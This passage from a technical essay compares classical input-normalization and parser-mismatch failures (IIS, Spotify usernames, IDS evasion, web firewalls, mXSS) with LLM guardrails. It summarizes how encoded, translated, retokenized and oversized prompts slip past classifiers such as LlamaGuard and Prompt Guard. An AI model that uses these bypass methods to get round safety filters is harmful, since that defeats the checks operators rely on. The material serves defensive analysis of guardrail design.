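Auth.js added the vulnerable code as a security measure. It began normalizing email addresses in version 4.10.3 in response to an earlier vulnerability, which GitLab also lists, and the 2026 flaw affects versions from 4.10.3 onward. The mechanism was already known by 2019, when the Black Hat talk *HostSplit* covered characters that normalization turns into punctuation with a special meaning in web addresses.

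By October 2026, a public database linked 74 vulnerabilities to MITRE's CWE-180. It published four of them, including the Auth.js flaw, within two days in July. Another was in JupyterLab, a programming environment that checked add-on names against a blocklist but normalized them less thoroughly than the installer did. A user could install a blocked add-on by spelling its name differently.

### Removal that creates forbidden text

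Cleaning can cause the same problem as decoding. Suppose a program rejects any file name that contains "draft" and then deletes hyphens. The name "dra-ft" passes the check, and deleting the hyphen turns it into "draft". MITRE's *CWE-181* covers this mistake, and the solution is again to run the check last.

Sometimes the program has no check and relies on deletion alone. If it deletes "draft" wherever it appears, the name "dradraftft" loses its middle five letters and becomes "draft". MITRE's *CWE-182* calls this a collapse into an unsafe value. Its real examples include a filter for malicious web scripts, which removed a script tag nested inside another one.

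A single round of deletion is not idempotent, since a second round would remove the "draft" that the first one created. A program can repeat the deletion until nothing changes, which always happens eventually because every round that deletes something shortens the text. The program can also reject the name instead of repairing it.

PromptArmor also removes text and passes on the rest, but it does not search for one fixed string, so the analogy with "draft" is loose. Shi and colleagues tested it with attacks that weren't designed around the deletion step, so the results don't show whether the leftover pieces can form a new instruction.

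### When a second pass changes the answer

The rule has an exception when T₁ and T₂ are the same idempotent normalizer N, because the second pass changes nothing and the earlier check still holds. Programmers rely on this whenever several parts of a system normalize the same input as a precaution.

In 2013, Spotify described an incident from some years before in which users could take over other people's accounts. Its software relied on converting usernames to a canonical form, so that "BigBird" and "bigbird" counted as the same name. A name in superscript capitals, however, took two passes to convert. The first turned the superscripts into the ordinary capitals "BIGBIRD", and the second turned those into "bigbird".

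An attacker could therefore register the superscript version of a victim's name. Spotify normalized the name once, found no existing account called "BIGBIRD", and created one. The attacker then requested a password reset for the new account, and Spotify emailed the attacker a link. But when the attacker used the link, the software normalized the name again and set the new password on the victim's account, "bigbird". The password change acted on N(N(x)), although Spotify had checked only N(x) for duplicates.

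The normalizer came from Twisted, a Python library, and followed a draft standard that was meant to make it idempotent. Idempotence was guaranteed only for characters in Unicode 3.2, which did not include these superscripts. Under Python 2.4, the function correctly rejected newer characters with an error. Upgrading to Python 2.5 changed a component the function depended on, so it stopped rejecting them and was no longer reliably idempotent.

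Spotify first suspended new registrations, then allowed only names that normalization left unchanged. This excluded harmless names such as "BigBird", which normalizes to "bigbird". The permanent fix was to run the normalizer twice and reject a name only if the second pass changed the result of the first. This allowed "BigBird" again, because the second pass leaves "bigbird" unchanged.

That test would be of little use with a paraphraser. Wang, Li and colleagues observed paraphrases that alternated, so a guardrail that accepted only stable ones would probably reject a large share of ordinary prompts. Their experiments included no safety check, so they don't show how often a second paraphrase would make an acceptable prompt unacceptable.

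A guardrail can avoid the question by generating one paraphrase, checking it, and sending that exact text to the target model. If it checks one paraphrase but generates another to send, or if a later component paraphrases the text again, the target model receives text that was not checked.

### Where to check a prompt

A classifier can check the original prompt P, the rewritten prompt N(P) or both.

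A guardrail that checks only P misses whatever the rewriting reveals or adds. This can happen even with a paraphraser, which isn't meant to decode anything. Ji and colleagues examined paraphrases of 100 prompts with gibberish suffixes and found that 83 of the suffixes had become readable instructions. A check before paraphrasing would have examined the gibberish, but the target model would have received the instructions. In tests by Jain and colleagues, the paraphraser sometimes answered a harmless prompt instead of rewording it, so the target model received text that the user had not written in any form. A classifier that decides which prompts to rewrite has the same limitation because it also runs before the rewriting.

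Checking P has a separate use, because only that check can block a prompt before the rewriter processes it. This matters when the rewriter is a language model, which may follow instructions in the prompt, as the answers from Jain and colleagues' paraphraser suggest.

A check on N(P) covers the text that the target model receives, as the classical rule requires, but rewriting can destroy evidence of an attack. A gibberish suffix is a strong sign of an attack, whereas its paraphrase may look like an ordinary request about tone or format. If the rewriting also disables the attack, missing it does no harm in that case, though the operator loses a clue that could help identify persistent attackers. A more serious possibility is that a paraphraser makes a harmful request sound milder but leaves its meaning clear enough for the target model to follow. The fixed tests did not measure this separately.

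Checking both versions covers both kinds of evidence, and *SRD-GUARD* does something close to this when it scores the original prompt together with its variants. However, a second check also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly blocks 2% of harmless prompts, and the two make their mistakes independently, together they block 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. Similar classifiers would probably make many of the same mistakes, which would keep false alarms lower, but the second check would also catch fewer of the attacks that the first one missed.

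Several of the defenses in the fixed tests need no separate input classifier. With plain paraphrasing, the check is the target model's own training to refuse harmful requests. It applies to the paraphrase, the same text the model would answer, so no rewriting can happen between the check and the answer. SmoothLLM runs its check even later, on finished answers.

### The last decoding happens inside the model

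An attacker gains little by encoding a request unless the target model can interpret it. So when an encoded attack works, the model itself has in effect decoded the text, after every check on the input has run. The model acts on T₃(N(P)), where T₃ is any translating, decoding or reassembling the model does as it processes the prompt.

Microsoft could fix IIS by removing an unnecessary decoding step. A model's developers can't remove its ability to understand many languages and formats, because that ability is part of what makes the model useful. Their situation is closer to that of Auth.js, whose check failed because of a conversion in other people's software. But Auth.js could run that conversion before its check because Unicode normalization follows a published standard, and no such standard covers everything a language model can understand.

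A guardrail can decode the forms it recognizes and pass on the plain text. The model then has less to decode, and for those forms the check and the model receive the same text. Forms the guardrail doesn't recognize still get through.

The other option is to check the model's answer, as backtranslation does, because the model has done its own decoding by then. But the answer may also be in a language or format that the check handles badly, in which case the reader does the last decoding, after the check.

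### DecipherGuard

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a classifier improves when it receives decoded text. The team developed the system while working with Transurban, a toll-road company that was deploying a language-model customer assistant.

DecipherGuard first tries to decode the prompt from Base64, a standard way to write data as letters, digits and a few symbols. If that fails, it runs a language detector, and if the text is Zulu, a translation service translates it into English. If the text is not Zulu, DecipherGuard tries the shifts of a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, until the detector recognizes English. Ordinary English needs no shift, so it stays unchanged.

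The result goes to LlamaGuard, a language model with 8 billion parameters that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Yang and colleagues added about 4 million parameters, which they trained to recognize jailbreaks, and left the original ones unchanged. They describe the system as a gate that blocks unsafe prompts before they reach the application. The decoding prepares prompts for the classifier, so the system is not a rewriting guardrail in the full sense.

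The researchers disguised each of 1,879 harmful prompts in ten ways, which gave 18,790 jailbreak prompts. Three of the disguises were Base64, the Caesar cipher and translation into Zulu. The others mostly used fixed templates, such as role-play, or hid the request in program code. The unmodified LlamaGuard flagged 81.64% of the plain harmful prompts but only 57.48% of the disguised ones.

That average combines very different results for different disguises. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts each system flagged. Every disguise has the same number of prompts, so the average for the other seven can be calculated from the overall rate.

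| Disguise | LlamaGuard | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55 | 98.74 |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84 | 84.91 |
| Zulu | 32.73 | 76.33 |
| The other seven, on average | 76.4 | 97.2 |
| All ten | 57.48 | 94.05 |

The three encodings account for about 20 of the 24 points that LlamaGuard lost. The other disguises reduced its detection rate only from 82% to 76% on average. A classifier that is fairly good at detecting harmful English can therefore miss nearly all of the same requests when they are encoded.

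DecipherGuard combines decoding with extra training, so its results alone don't show what the decoding achieved. Yang and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. On the prompts they had set aside for testing, LlamaGuard flagged 57.65% by itself, 76.23% with the decoders, 92.31% with the extra training and 94.05% with both. (The introduction to the study gives 92.09% for the full system, but that figure is too low to fit the study's own overall score.)

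The decoders alone added 18.6 points. If they had restored every encoded prompt perfectly, and LlamaGuard had then flagged those prompts as often as plain English ones, the gain would have been about 20.5 points. Decoding first therefore recovered roughly nine tenths of the points lost to the encodings. It added only 38 milliseconds to a check that took 333.

Extra training helped more than decoding, and adding the decoders to the trained classifier gained less than two points. Without any decoding, the trained classifier flagged 92.31% of prompts overall, so it must have flagged at least 74% of the encoded ones, even if it caught every prompt with the other seven disguises. It may have learned to understand the encodings, or it may have learned to treat all encoded text as unsafe, because every training example was a jailbreak prompt labeled "unsafe".

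The tests can't separate these explanations, since all the encoded prompts in them were harmful. The 2,000 harmless prompts were ordinary instructions with no disguise. The study combines the share of attacks caught, D, and the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, F, in a single score:

√(D · (1 − F)).

Solving for F gives about 0.1% for LlamaGuard, with or without the decoders, and about 1% after the extra training. These rates are low, but they don't measure how often the trained system would block a customer's harmless question in Zulu.

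Yang and colleagues counted how many prompts each guardrail flagged but did not send any to a target model, so some prompts that got through might have produced no harmful answer. The test was also fixed, and the decoders matched its three encodings. DecipherGuard applies at most one decoder to a prompt, and the researchers did not test combinations of encodings.

The full system did best on Base64, which software can reverse exactly. It did less well on the Caesar cipher, where it has to guess the shift, and worst on Zulu, where translation is only approximate. The extra training also affected these rates, and the separate tests of the decoders give only overall figures. Still, we would expect this order if checks benefit most from conversions that resemble classical normalization.

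### How far the lesson carries over

The evidence supports the old rule of checking after decoding well when the decoding is mechanical. A classifier that runs before decoding can miss almost everything the decoding would reveal, and LlamaGuard's results measure how much it misses. Those results come from a detector, but the same reasoning applies to a guardrail that sends the decoded text to the target model.

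The support for checking after the rewrite is weaker when the rewrite is a paraphrase. The argument about T₁ and T₂ holds for any rewriting because it doesn't depend on a canonical form, and the readable suffixes that Ji and colleagues found show that paraphrasing can change what a check would have to detect. But neither they nor Yang and colleagues compared the same classifier's results before and after a paraphrase. We therefore don't know how much the order matters for a paraphrasing guardrail, though checking the final text is a sensible default.

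The rule also gives language models less protection than web servers, whose engineers can place the check after the last decoding and know that nothing will change the path again. Even if a guardrail's developers place the check after their own last step, the target model may still pick up a meaning in the text that the classifier missed.

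## What if the guardrail and the model read the same text differently?

A filter can fail even if nothing changes the text after the check, because the protected program may interpret the text differently than the filter did. Security researchers described this mismatch in detail in the 1990s, when they studied systems that monitor network traffic.

### Monitors that lost track of the data

Computers send data in small packets, which the receiver puts back in order. An intrusion detection system copies the packets as they pass, puts the copies in order, and searches them for signs of known attacks. The search is useful only if the detection system reconstructs the same data as the receiver. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) described two ways to make the data differ. Insertion uses packets that only the detection system accepts, and evasion uses packets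 that only the receiver accepts.

Suppose a monitor looks for the folder name "drafts", and each letter travels in its own packet. The monitor misses the name if it accepts an extra packet containing an x that the receiver discards, because it reads "draxfts" while the receiver reads "drafts". It also misses the name if it discards the valid packet containing the f, because it then reads "drats".

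Making the monitor reject more packets prevents insertion but makes evasion easier, and making it accept more has the opposite effect. The monitor has to process packets the same way as the receiver, and receivers differ. When overlapping pieces of a packet contained conflicting data, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while 4.4BSD, a version of Unix, sometimes let the newer data replace it. Without a record of the receiver's operating system, the monitor can't determine from the packets alone which data the receiver kept.

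Ptacek and Newsham tested four commercial monitors. They sent a well-known web server attack to a target computer in unusual sequences of packets, and the target's output showed whether the attack had arrived. The table covers 11 of their 27 tests. Fragments are the pieces that networks routinely split large packets into. The target discarded the invalid packets because they had faults such as a wrong checksum, so a monitor that reported an attack was mistaken.

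| Product | Attacks detected when sent in fragments | False alarms from invalid packets | Attack in the packet that opens a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSecure | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 | Detected |
| NetRanger | 0 of 6 | 1 of 2 | Missed |
| SessionWall-3 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 3 | Missed |
| NFR | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 | Detected |

No product detected an attack sent in fragments, although fragmentation is normal on the internet. NFR could reassemble fragments but still missed the attack.

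The other two columns fit the trade-off between insertion and evasion. SessionWall-3, the strictest product, ignored every invalid packet but missed the attack in the opening packet. RealSecure and NFR did the reverse. This evidence is weak because it covers only four products and the last column is based on a single test. Ptacek and Newsham also warned against treating the number of failed tests as a score, and they ran fewer tests on NetRanger, which they could access only through another organization that owned a copy.

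Many of the faults were ordinary bugs, such as not verifying a checksum. Others couldn't be fixed within the monitor, because it needed facts about the receiver that the packets didn't contain. One later response was the traffic normalizer, a device that rewrites packets so that the monitor and the receiver interpret them the same way.

### Web firewalls

A web application firewall stands between a website and its visitors and blocks requests that contain attacks. To find an attack, the firewall must first work out where each field of a request begins and ends. The website's software then does the same with different code.

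*WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) searched for requests that firewalls and the web applications behind them interpret differently. The researchers started with valid requests containing a plain attack that all five firewalls in the study normally block. A program then altered other parts of each request, such as the headers or the markers between fields, and left the attack unchanged. Attackers have traditionally disguised the attack itself, which is the problem that decoding addresses.

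The program tested 373,670 requests against the firewalls and popular web frameworks, the software developers use to build sites. A request counted as a bypass only if the firewall let it through and the framework then recovered the attack intact. Most of the firewalls let through requests they couldn't parse, so without the second condition the researchers could have counted more than half of the altered requests as successes, including many that no website could parse.

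Akhavani and colleagues found 1,207 unique bypasses after removing redundant alterations. JSON accounted for 557, multipart forms for 351 and XML for 299, all common formats for packaging data. They counted bypasses separately for each pair of firewall and framework, so the same technique can count more than once. The study's summary lists all five firewalls as bypassed, but its results report bypasses only for Cloudflare's, Google's, Microsoft's and the open-source ModSecurity, and none for Amazon's.

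Amazon's result suggests that a firewall can avoid these mismatches when a written standard defines the format. The researchers also built a repair on that basis, called HTTP-Normalizer. It parses multipart forms according to the standard's grammar, rejects any that break the rules, and rewrites the rest in a consistent format. In a test on 63 of the bypasses, it rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked those eight.

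The defense therefore relied mostly on rejecting malformed input. A guardrail for prompts can't rely on rejection as much, because people write in fragments, misspell words and mix languages for innocent reasons. It can refuse unusual characters, but no grammar separates valid requests from malformed ones.

### When the browser reads the cleaned text again

HTML sanitizers resemble rewriting guardrails more closely, because they too change untrusted text and pass on the result. A webmail service, for example, uses one to remove scripts from incoming messages while keeping the formatting. The sanitizer parses the message, removes anything dangerous and turns the rest back into text. The browser then parses that text with its own parser.

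*mXSS Attacks* (Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues, 2013) showed that, on an important class of websites, the browser could change a sanitizer's output before displaying it. Sanitizers had been built on the assumption that the browser would display more or less what they wrote. When a page inserted text through innerHTML, a common browser feature, the browser could rewrite the text internally, partly to save processing time. Each major browser family did this differently, and the specification described none of it. Some of these changes turned harmless markup into a script that ran.

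The researchers described seven varieties of this attack, six of them new, and every sanitizer they tested was vulnerable at the time. The text contained no script when the sanitizer examined it, so a longer list of forbidden scripts would not have helped. In most of the webmail services, displaying a message did not trigger the attack, but clicking "Reply" could, because the reply editor processed the text again.

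This failure comes partly from the order of the steps, as with the double decoding in IIS, because the browser changes the text after the sanitizer checks it. But a website's developers couldn't run their sanitizer after the last change, because that change happened in a browser that another company wrote and the visitor chose. They would have had to predict what several browsers would do.

The problem remained more than a decade later. *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024) tested 11 sanitizers, written for five programming languages, on generated markup that is hard to parse, and automatically bypassed nine of them. All 11 also removed harmless content, so the parsing errors caused harm even without an attack. An attacker could even get a sanitizer to turn harmless markup into a dangerous script, in which case the website would have been safer if the sanitizer had left the text alone.

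Many websites use custom sanitizers. In *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild*, Klein, Barber and colleagues (2022) found 705 different ones on the 20,000 most popular sites and judged 12.5% of them insecure. That figure covers more than interpretation mismatches, since a sanitizer can also fail through a simple mistake, such as replacing only the first dangerous character. Klein and colleagues also blamed lenient browsers, which display even malformed markup. This is convenient for visitors but makes it harder to predict how the browser will interpret a page. They argued for building a sanitizer into the browser so that it could use the browser's own parser instead of a second one.

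Language models are even more lenient. They can often interpret text that is misspelled, badly formatted or in a mixture of languages, so a filter has to account for many more possible readings.

### Four sources of mismatch around a language model

Llama Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small classifiers from Meta, is a well-documented example of a guardrail that reads text differently from the model behind it. The classifiers only label prompts as benign or malicious, but a guardrail that rewrites prompts could use one to check its output. Meta's developer documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes them as designed to support the Llama 4 models.

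A classifier and a target model may split the same text into different tokens. According to the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* on Hugging Face, Meta built the classifiers on Microsoft's DeBERTa models, not on Llama, and modified the tokenizer to resist attacks that insert spaces or break words into fragments. These attacks are useful only if the target model can still understand text that confuses the classifier. Meta's change makes the classifier harder to confuse, but it doesn't make both models read text the same way.

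One component may normalize Unicode characters while another leaves them unchanged. Auth.js had this problem when its check and the mail software treated different characters as an @ sign. The same can happen if a guardrail normalizes only the copy of the text that its classifier receives, so the classifier might get "81/2" while the target model gets "8½". The model card for Llama Prompt Guard 2 doesn't mention Unicode normalization, so developers who want it have to decide which component receives the normalized text.

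**Context length.** Llama Prompt Guard 2 can read only 512 tokens at once, so Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel. *Prompt Overflow* (2026), an attack study, found that attackers can exploit the difference between guardrails' limits and those of target models, which can reach 400,000 tokens.

A prompt of 400,000 tokens needs at least 782 segments. Splitting ensures that the classifier reads every token, but it reads each segment separately, while the target model reads them together. Splitting also causes more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of harmless ten-segment prompts. At 100 segments the figure is 63%. Errors within one document probably tend to occur together, which would lower these figures. A developer who scans long documents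 still has to choose between more false alarms and a less sensitive threshold.

The classifier may be worse at interpreting text than the target model. Llama Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 22 million and 86 million parameters. In English, the smaller version gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt 99.5% of the time, but on a multilingual test it does so only 94.2% of the time. The larger version drops only from 99.8% to 99.5%. Meta explains that no multilingual version of the smaller base model was available.

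The smaller version takes 19 milliseconds per check, compared with 92 for the larger one. A guardrail runs on every prompt, so developers have a strong reason to make it much smaller than the model it protects. Larger classifiers can miss harmful prompts too. LlamaGuard, with 8 billion parameters, missed nearly all the harmful Base64 prompts that Yang and colleagues gave it. This is a mismatch only if the target model can read Base64, which their study didn't test.

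### Same bytes, different behavior

The tokenizer can cause a mismatch even when no second model is involved. A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one fixed way, called its canonical tokenization, but other splits produce the same text when rejoined. The word "notes" can be split in 2⁴ = 16 ways, including leaving it whole, if every piece is in the model's vocabulary. A sentence can be split in far more ways. Non-canonical splits almost never appear in training.

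Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested how a model's refusals change when the same text is split into tokens differently. They gave harmful requests to their main model, the open chat model OLMo-2-7B, and had Llama Guard 3 judge the answers. With canonical tokens, none of the answers were unsafe. With random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens, 22.8% of attempts produced an unsafe answer. When a program searched for the most effective split of each request, the attack success rate was 40%.

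A classifier that reads the text can't detect differences in how it is tokenized, since every version contains the same bytes. Its decision may be correct for the canonical tokens but still not predict what the model will do with the others.

To find out why refusals weakened, Wolf and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of a prompt from a model's internal activations. One probe distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, and another sorted harmful prompts into six topics. The researchers trained both on canonical prompts and applied them to the same requests split differently.

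| Tokenization of harmful prompts | Recognized as harmful | Topic identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many extra tokens as the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Found by the search | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would have been right 35% of the time. Random splitting reduced the information about both topic and harm. The search reduced the sign of harm much further but left the topic about as easy to identify as random splitting did. So the model could still represent roughly what a request was about while losing the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal.

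An intervention supports this explanation. The researchers took the 80 attacked prompts that had drawn unsafe answers and added the missing signal back as the model responded. The model then refused 78.7% of them, and unsafe answers fell to 5%. Adding a random signal of the same strength left 92.5% of the answers unsafe. The model could still refuse, but the unusual tokens had failed to trigger a refusal. The probes and this intervention covered only OLMo, and the harm probe's results come from 63 prompts.

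Even a single model can therefore treat the same text inconsistently, understanding a request well enough to answer it but not in the way that leads to a refusal. Using the target model as its own guardrail would remove differences in vocabulary, context length and general ability, but the model might still fail to refuse harmful requests it can understand.

The attack works only if the attacker can choose the tokens directly. People who run an open model themselves can do that, as can users of a service that accepts token IDs. Users of an ordinary chat window can't, because the service's own tokenizer splits their text.

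A service that does accept tokens could convert them to text and tokenize that text again. This would be a normalizer in the strict classical sense, because all splits of one text would produce the same tokens, the text would keep every byte, and a second pass would change nothing. Wolf and colleagues didn't test this defense, but by definition it would give the model the canonical tokens, and the model gave no unsafe answers to those in their tests.

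### What this means for retokenization as a defense

The retokenization defense that Jain and colleagues tested deliberately splits prompts into unusual tokens. It made gibberish-suffix attacks less effective on Vicuna and Guanaco but not on Falcon, and the researchers suspected that unfamiliar tokens might weaken refusals.

On OLMo, randomly splitting prompts raised the share of unsafe answers from 0% to 22.8% without any suffix or search. A defense that splits prompts this heavily could stop some suffixes but also cause the model to answer plain harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Whether the defense helps on balance depends on how many harmful requests come with a suffix and how much splitting changes the rate of unsafe answers with and without one.

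The two studies are not directly comparable. Jain and colleagues skipped 40% of the tokenizer's merges, which may break up a prompt less than adding 21 to 40 tokens to a short request. The effect of splitting also varies by position. When Wolf and colleagues split one token at a time at 526 positions in ordinary sentences, 39% of the splits made it slightly easier for the base version of OLMo to predict the text that followed. Most of the others did little harm, but a few did a lot. A mild random split could therefore be nearly harmless for one request but not for another.

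Random spelling changes had a similar effect. With eight random character substitutions in each harmful request, OLMo's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 19.5%. This result is relevant to defenses such as SmoothLLM that alter characters at random. However, SmoothLLM takes a vote over several altered copies, so an occasional unsafe answer would usually be outvoted.

Training can repair much of the weakness. Wolf and colleagues used what they called consistency training, fine-tuning OLMo to respond to a retokenized prompt as the original model did to the canonical one. In its main form, this reduced the success rate of the searched attack from 40% to 2%, while false refusals on a set of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts barely changed (6.8% compared with 6.5%).

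The training worked well only when its examples included harmful prompts and split the text heavily. When it included no harmful prompts, the attack still succeeded 31.5% of the time. When it used mild splits that lengthened prompts by 28% on average, the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time. The successful version used splits that made prompts about 3.6 times as long. Smaller Llama and Gemma models also became more resistant to the attack, although the training reduced accuracy somewhat on general benchmarks.

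In principle, a model with this training should better tolerate retokenization as a defense. But the version that reduced the attack's success rate to 2% on OLMo made both OLMo and Gemma more vulnerable to BEAST, an attack that adds a suffix. Retokenization is supposed to stop such suffixes, so combining it with the training might help less than their separate results suggest. Wolf and colleagues didn't test the combination. One variant of the training reduced the success of both attacks on all three models, but it also caused the largest drop in benchmark accuracy on the two smaller ones.

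### What a shared rewrite can remove

Write F(x) for the filter's reading of a text x, and M(x) for the target model's reading. Let A be the set of readings that the guardrail's developers consider acceptable. A mismatch lets an attack through when

F(x) ∈ A but M(x) ∉ A.

If a rewriting guardrail gives both components the same new text N(x), the condition becomes

F(N(x)) ∈ A but M(N(x)) ∉ A.

The rewriter leaves F and M unchanged and only limits which texts reach them, so it removes a mismatch completely only if F and M agree about every text it can produce. HTTP-Normalizer comes close to this for multipart forms because it writes them in one narrow format that firewalls and frameworks both parse correctly.

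The same approach helps with some mismatches around language models. If the rewriter replaces look-alike characters, deletes invisible ones, and passes the cleaned text to both the classifier and the target model, neither has to process the original characters. Any rewriter that outputs text also discards a user's unusual tokens, because the target's tokenizer processes the new text from scratch. The classifier and the target model may still use different tokenizers, but both now receive ordinary text that resembles their training data.

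Systems that convert text only for their detectors can end up checking a different request from the one the model answers. *Sentra-Guard* gives its detectors an English translation, so if the translation is wrong, they classify a request the user didn't make. If the target model received that translation too, the check and the answer would at least concern the same request, but honest users whose questions were mistranslated would get answers to the wrong questions.

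A rewriter can deal with context length only by making the prompt short enough to fit in the classifier's context window. Summarizing does that but loses details, and this loss made Vicuna much worse at following instructions in tests by Ji and colleagues. A paraphrase of a long document is usually still long, so the classifier still has to process it in segments.

Differences in capability are harder to judge, because a rewriter that is itself a language model adds a third reading of the prompt. If it interprets the prompt better than the classifier does, it can restate the meaning in words the classifier recognizes. Something like this happened when paraphrasing turned gibberish suffixes into readable instructions, and when decoding helped LlamaGuard detect encoded requests. But the classifier then depends on the rewriter's interpretation, and the target model may still infer more from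 the new text than the classifier does. The fixed tests of paraphrasing by Jain and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues didn't check for this possible weakness, because they didn't compare how a classifier and a target model read the text.

Evidence from a related kind of guardrail suggests that text in a clean format can still be misinterpreted. *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) studied attacks on models that approve or block an agent's actions. Giving these models only parsed values cut one attack's average success rate from 53% to 0%, but another attack still succeeded at average rates of 20.3% to 50.0%.

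### How well the old lesson predicts

The classical lesson predicts real weaknesses in language-model guardrails, but the evidence is stronger for some sources of mismatch than for others. It is strongest for context length, where the limits are published, and for capability, where classifiers miss requests in languages or encodings they handle badly. The tokenizer effect is also well demonstrated, but only on small open models and for attackers who can choose the tokens. Unicode mismatches have caused failures in ordinary software and could affect guardrails in the same way, but this is inferred by analogy rather than measured.

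Input-normalization bypasses provide a qualified argument for guardrails that rewrite prompts. Sending the same cleaned text to the classifier and the target model removes disagreements about characters and tokens, and it is safer than cleaning only the classifier's copy. But it doesn't give a small classifier a large model's ability to interpret text. And because no specification settles which reading of an English prompt is right, developers can test for disagreements and reduce them but can't show that none remain.

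## What did network engineers learn from rewriting traffic in transit?

A monitor that only copies passing traffic can't determine how every receiver will interpret it. To address this, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a traffic normalizer that sits between the internet and an organization's network and rewrites incoming packets before they reach the monitor or the receiving computer. The normalizer is the closest classical precedent for a rewriting guardrail, and much of the paper deals with the drawbacks of rewriting.

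### Why monitors lose track

Some monitors don't implement the whole protocol, like those that missed fragmented attacks in Ptacek and Newsham's tests. Better programming can solve this problem.

A monitor may also lack information about the receiver, such as which version of conflicting data the receiver's operating system keeps. The standards don't always specify which version to keep.

The remaining cause is a lack of information about the network. Each packet has a time-to-live (TTL), a number that every router reduces by one, and the router at which it reaches zero discards the packet. Without a record of how many routers remain, the monitor can't determine whether a packet with a low TTL will reach the receiver. But attackers can sometimes discover such facts about the receiver or the network by sending probes.

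Handley and colleagues give an example that exploits both kinds of missing information. TCP, the protocol that turns packets into a continuous stream, numbers the data so that the receiver can put it in order. An attacker pretends one packet got lost, so the receiver holds the data that follows until the missing packet arrives. The attacker then sends two versions of each of the next four letters, as if resending lost data. One set of letters spells "nice" and the other spells "root", the name of the administrator's account on Unix systems.

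The packets that spell "nice" have TTLs too low to reach the receiver, so the receiver gets "root". The monitor sees all eight packets but cannot tell which ones reach the receiver. Even if all eight arrived, the result would depend on whether the receiver's software keeps the first version or the second.

### Following every interpretation

A monitor that can't determine which of two interpretations is right can split its analysis and continue with both, which Handley and colleagues call bifurcating analysis. This works when one unknown fact determines the right interpretation for a whole connection. For example, some computers erase a character when they receive the code for Backspace, and others when they receive the code for Delete. Two parallel analyses cover both kinds of computer, however much the user types.

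The method fails when every packet adds a new choice. If each of n letters has two versions, the monitor has to follow 2ⁿ possible texts. Four letters give 16, including "rice" and "roct", and 20 give more than a million, so an attacker can overwhelm the monitor with very little traffic.

*SRD-GUARD* does something similar on a small scale when it scores several variants of a request. Limiting the number of variants limits the computation, but they may not cover every way the target model might interpret the prompt.

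An organization could instead run a monitor on each computer, where the monitor has direct access to the data that programs receive. But the organization would lose the convenience of watching a whole site from a few points. It could also give a network monitor a database of every computer and route, but the monitor would still need a model of how each operating system and application behaves.

A normalizer avoids all this by choosing one version itself. In the example, it forwards whichever version of each letter arrives first and overwrites the later one to match, so the monitor and the receiver both get "noct". Faulty software sometimes sends conflicting data by accident, but those connections are already broken, so honest users lose little.

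### Seventy-three normalizations

Handley and colleagues looked for other ambiguities by going through each header field of four internet protocols. For each one, they considered how an attacker could exploit its possible values, what a normalizer could do about it, and what that would break. They listed 73 normalizations, and their program, norm, performed 54 of them.

Many of these normalizations discard packets that no correct program would send. Others make a small repair. For example, the standard requires one bit in each packet to be zero. Norm clears that bit instead of discarding the packet, so if a later standard gives the bit a meaning, connections will lose the new feature but keep working. The researchers also normalized fields for which they knew of no attack, in case they had missed one.

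Network engineers tested the traffic normalizer norm partly by feeding its output back into it and checking that the second pass changed nothing, which is a practical test of idempotence.

The normalizer norm made 112,308 changes to a recording of 100,000 packets from a laboratory's internet link, an average of more than one per packet. Most were simple, such as raising the TTL, and only 757 involved TCP. A normalizer therefore mostly alters legitimate traffic, which is acceptable only if the changes do no harm.

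### What the rewriting breaks

Some legal packets are still ambiguous, including those with a low TTL. A normalizer can raise the TTL enough for the packet to reach any computer on the internal network. But this breaks traceroute, a standard tool for diagnosing networks, which sends packets with low TTLs on purpose and works out the route from the routers that report discarding them. Raising the TTL could also let packets circulate forever if a faulty route kept sending them back through the normalizer.

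Another normalization clears a flag that stops routers from splitting a packet. This prevents an attacker from using the flag to get some packets dropped, but it also disables a method computers use to find the largest packet a route can carry. Handley and colleagues left each site to decide which of these losses to accept. They believed people often underestimate the long-term value of preserving a protocol's behavior.

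A normalizer can't correctly repair one ambiguity in TCP without information about the receiving program. TCP lets a sender mark a character as urgent, and the program's settings determine whether that character stays in the ordinary text. If the sender marks the "b" in "robot", the program gets either "robot" or "root", and both are valid. The researchers thought this would rarely matter, because the programs they knew keep one setting for a whole connection, so a monitor could follow both interpretations with little extra work.

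### Memory, restarts and overload

A normalizer has to store data until the receiver confirms it, so that it can make any later version match the first. It also has to hold fragments until it can assemble the whole packet. An attacker can fill this memory with fragments that never form a complete packet. Handley and colleagues suggested limiting the memory and discarding the oldest fragments first, since the fragments of a legitimate packet tend to arrive together.

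Checking resent data remained difficult. Vutukuru, Balakrishnan and Paxson (2008) found that storing all unconfirmed data takes far too much memory on fast links. Storing only hashes (short fingerprints of the data) saves memory, but the normalizer then can't check some resent data.

Administrators also have to restart a normalizer now and then, for example to change its settings, and it then has no record of the connections already in progress. Cutting every unrecorded connection would disrupt honest users at each restart, but accepting them all would let an attacker flood the normalizer with packets from connections that don't exist.

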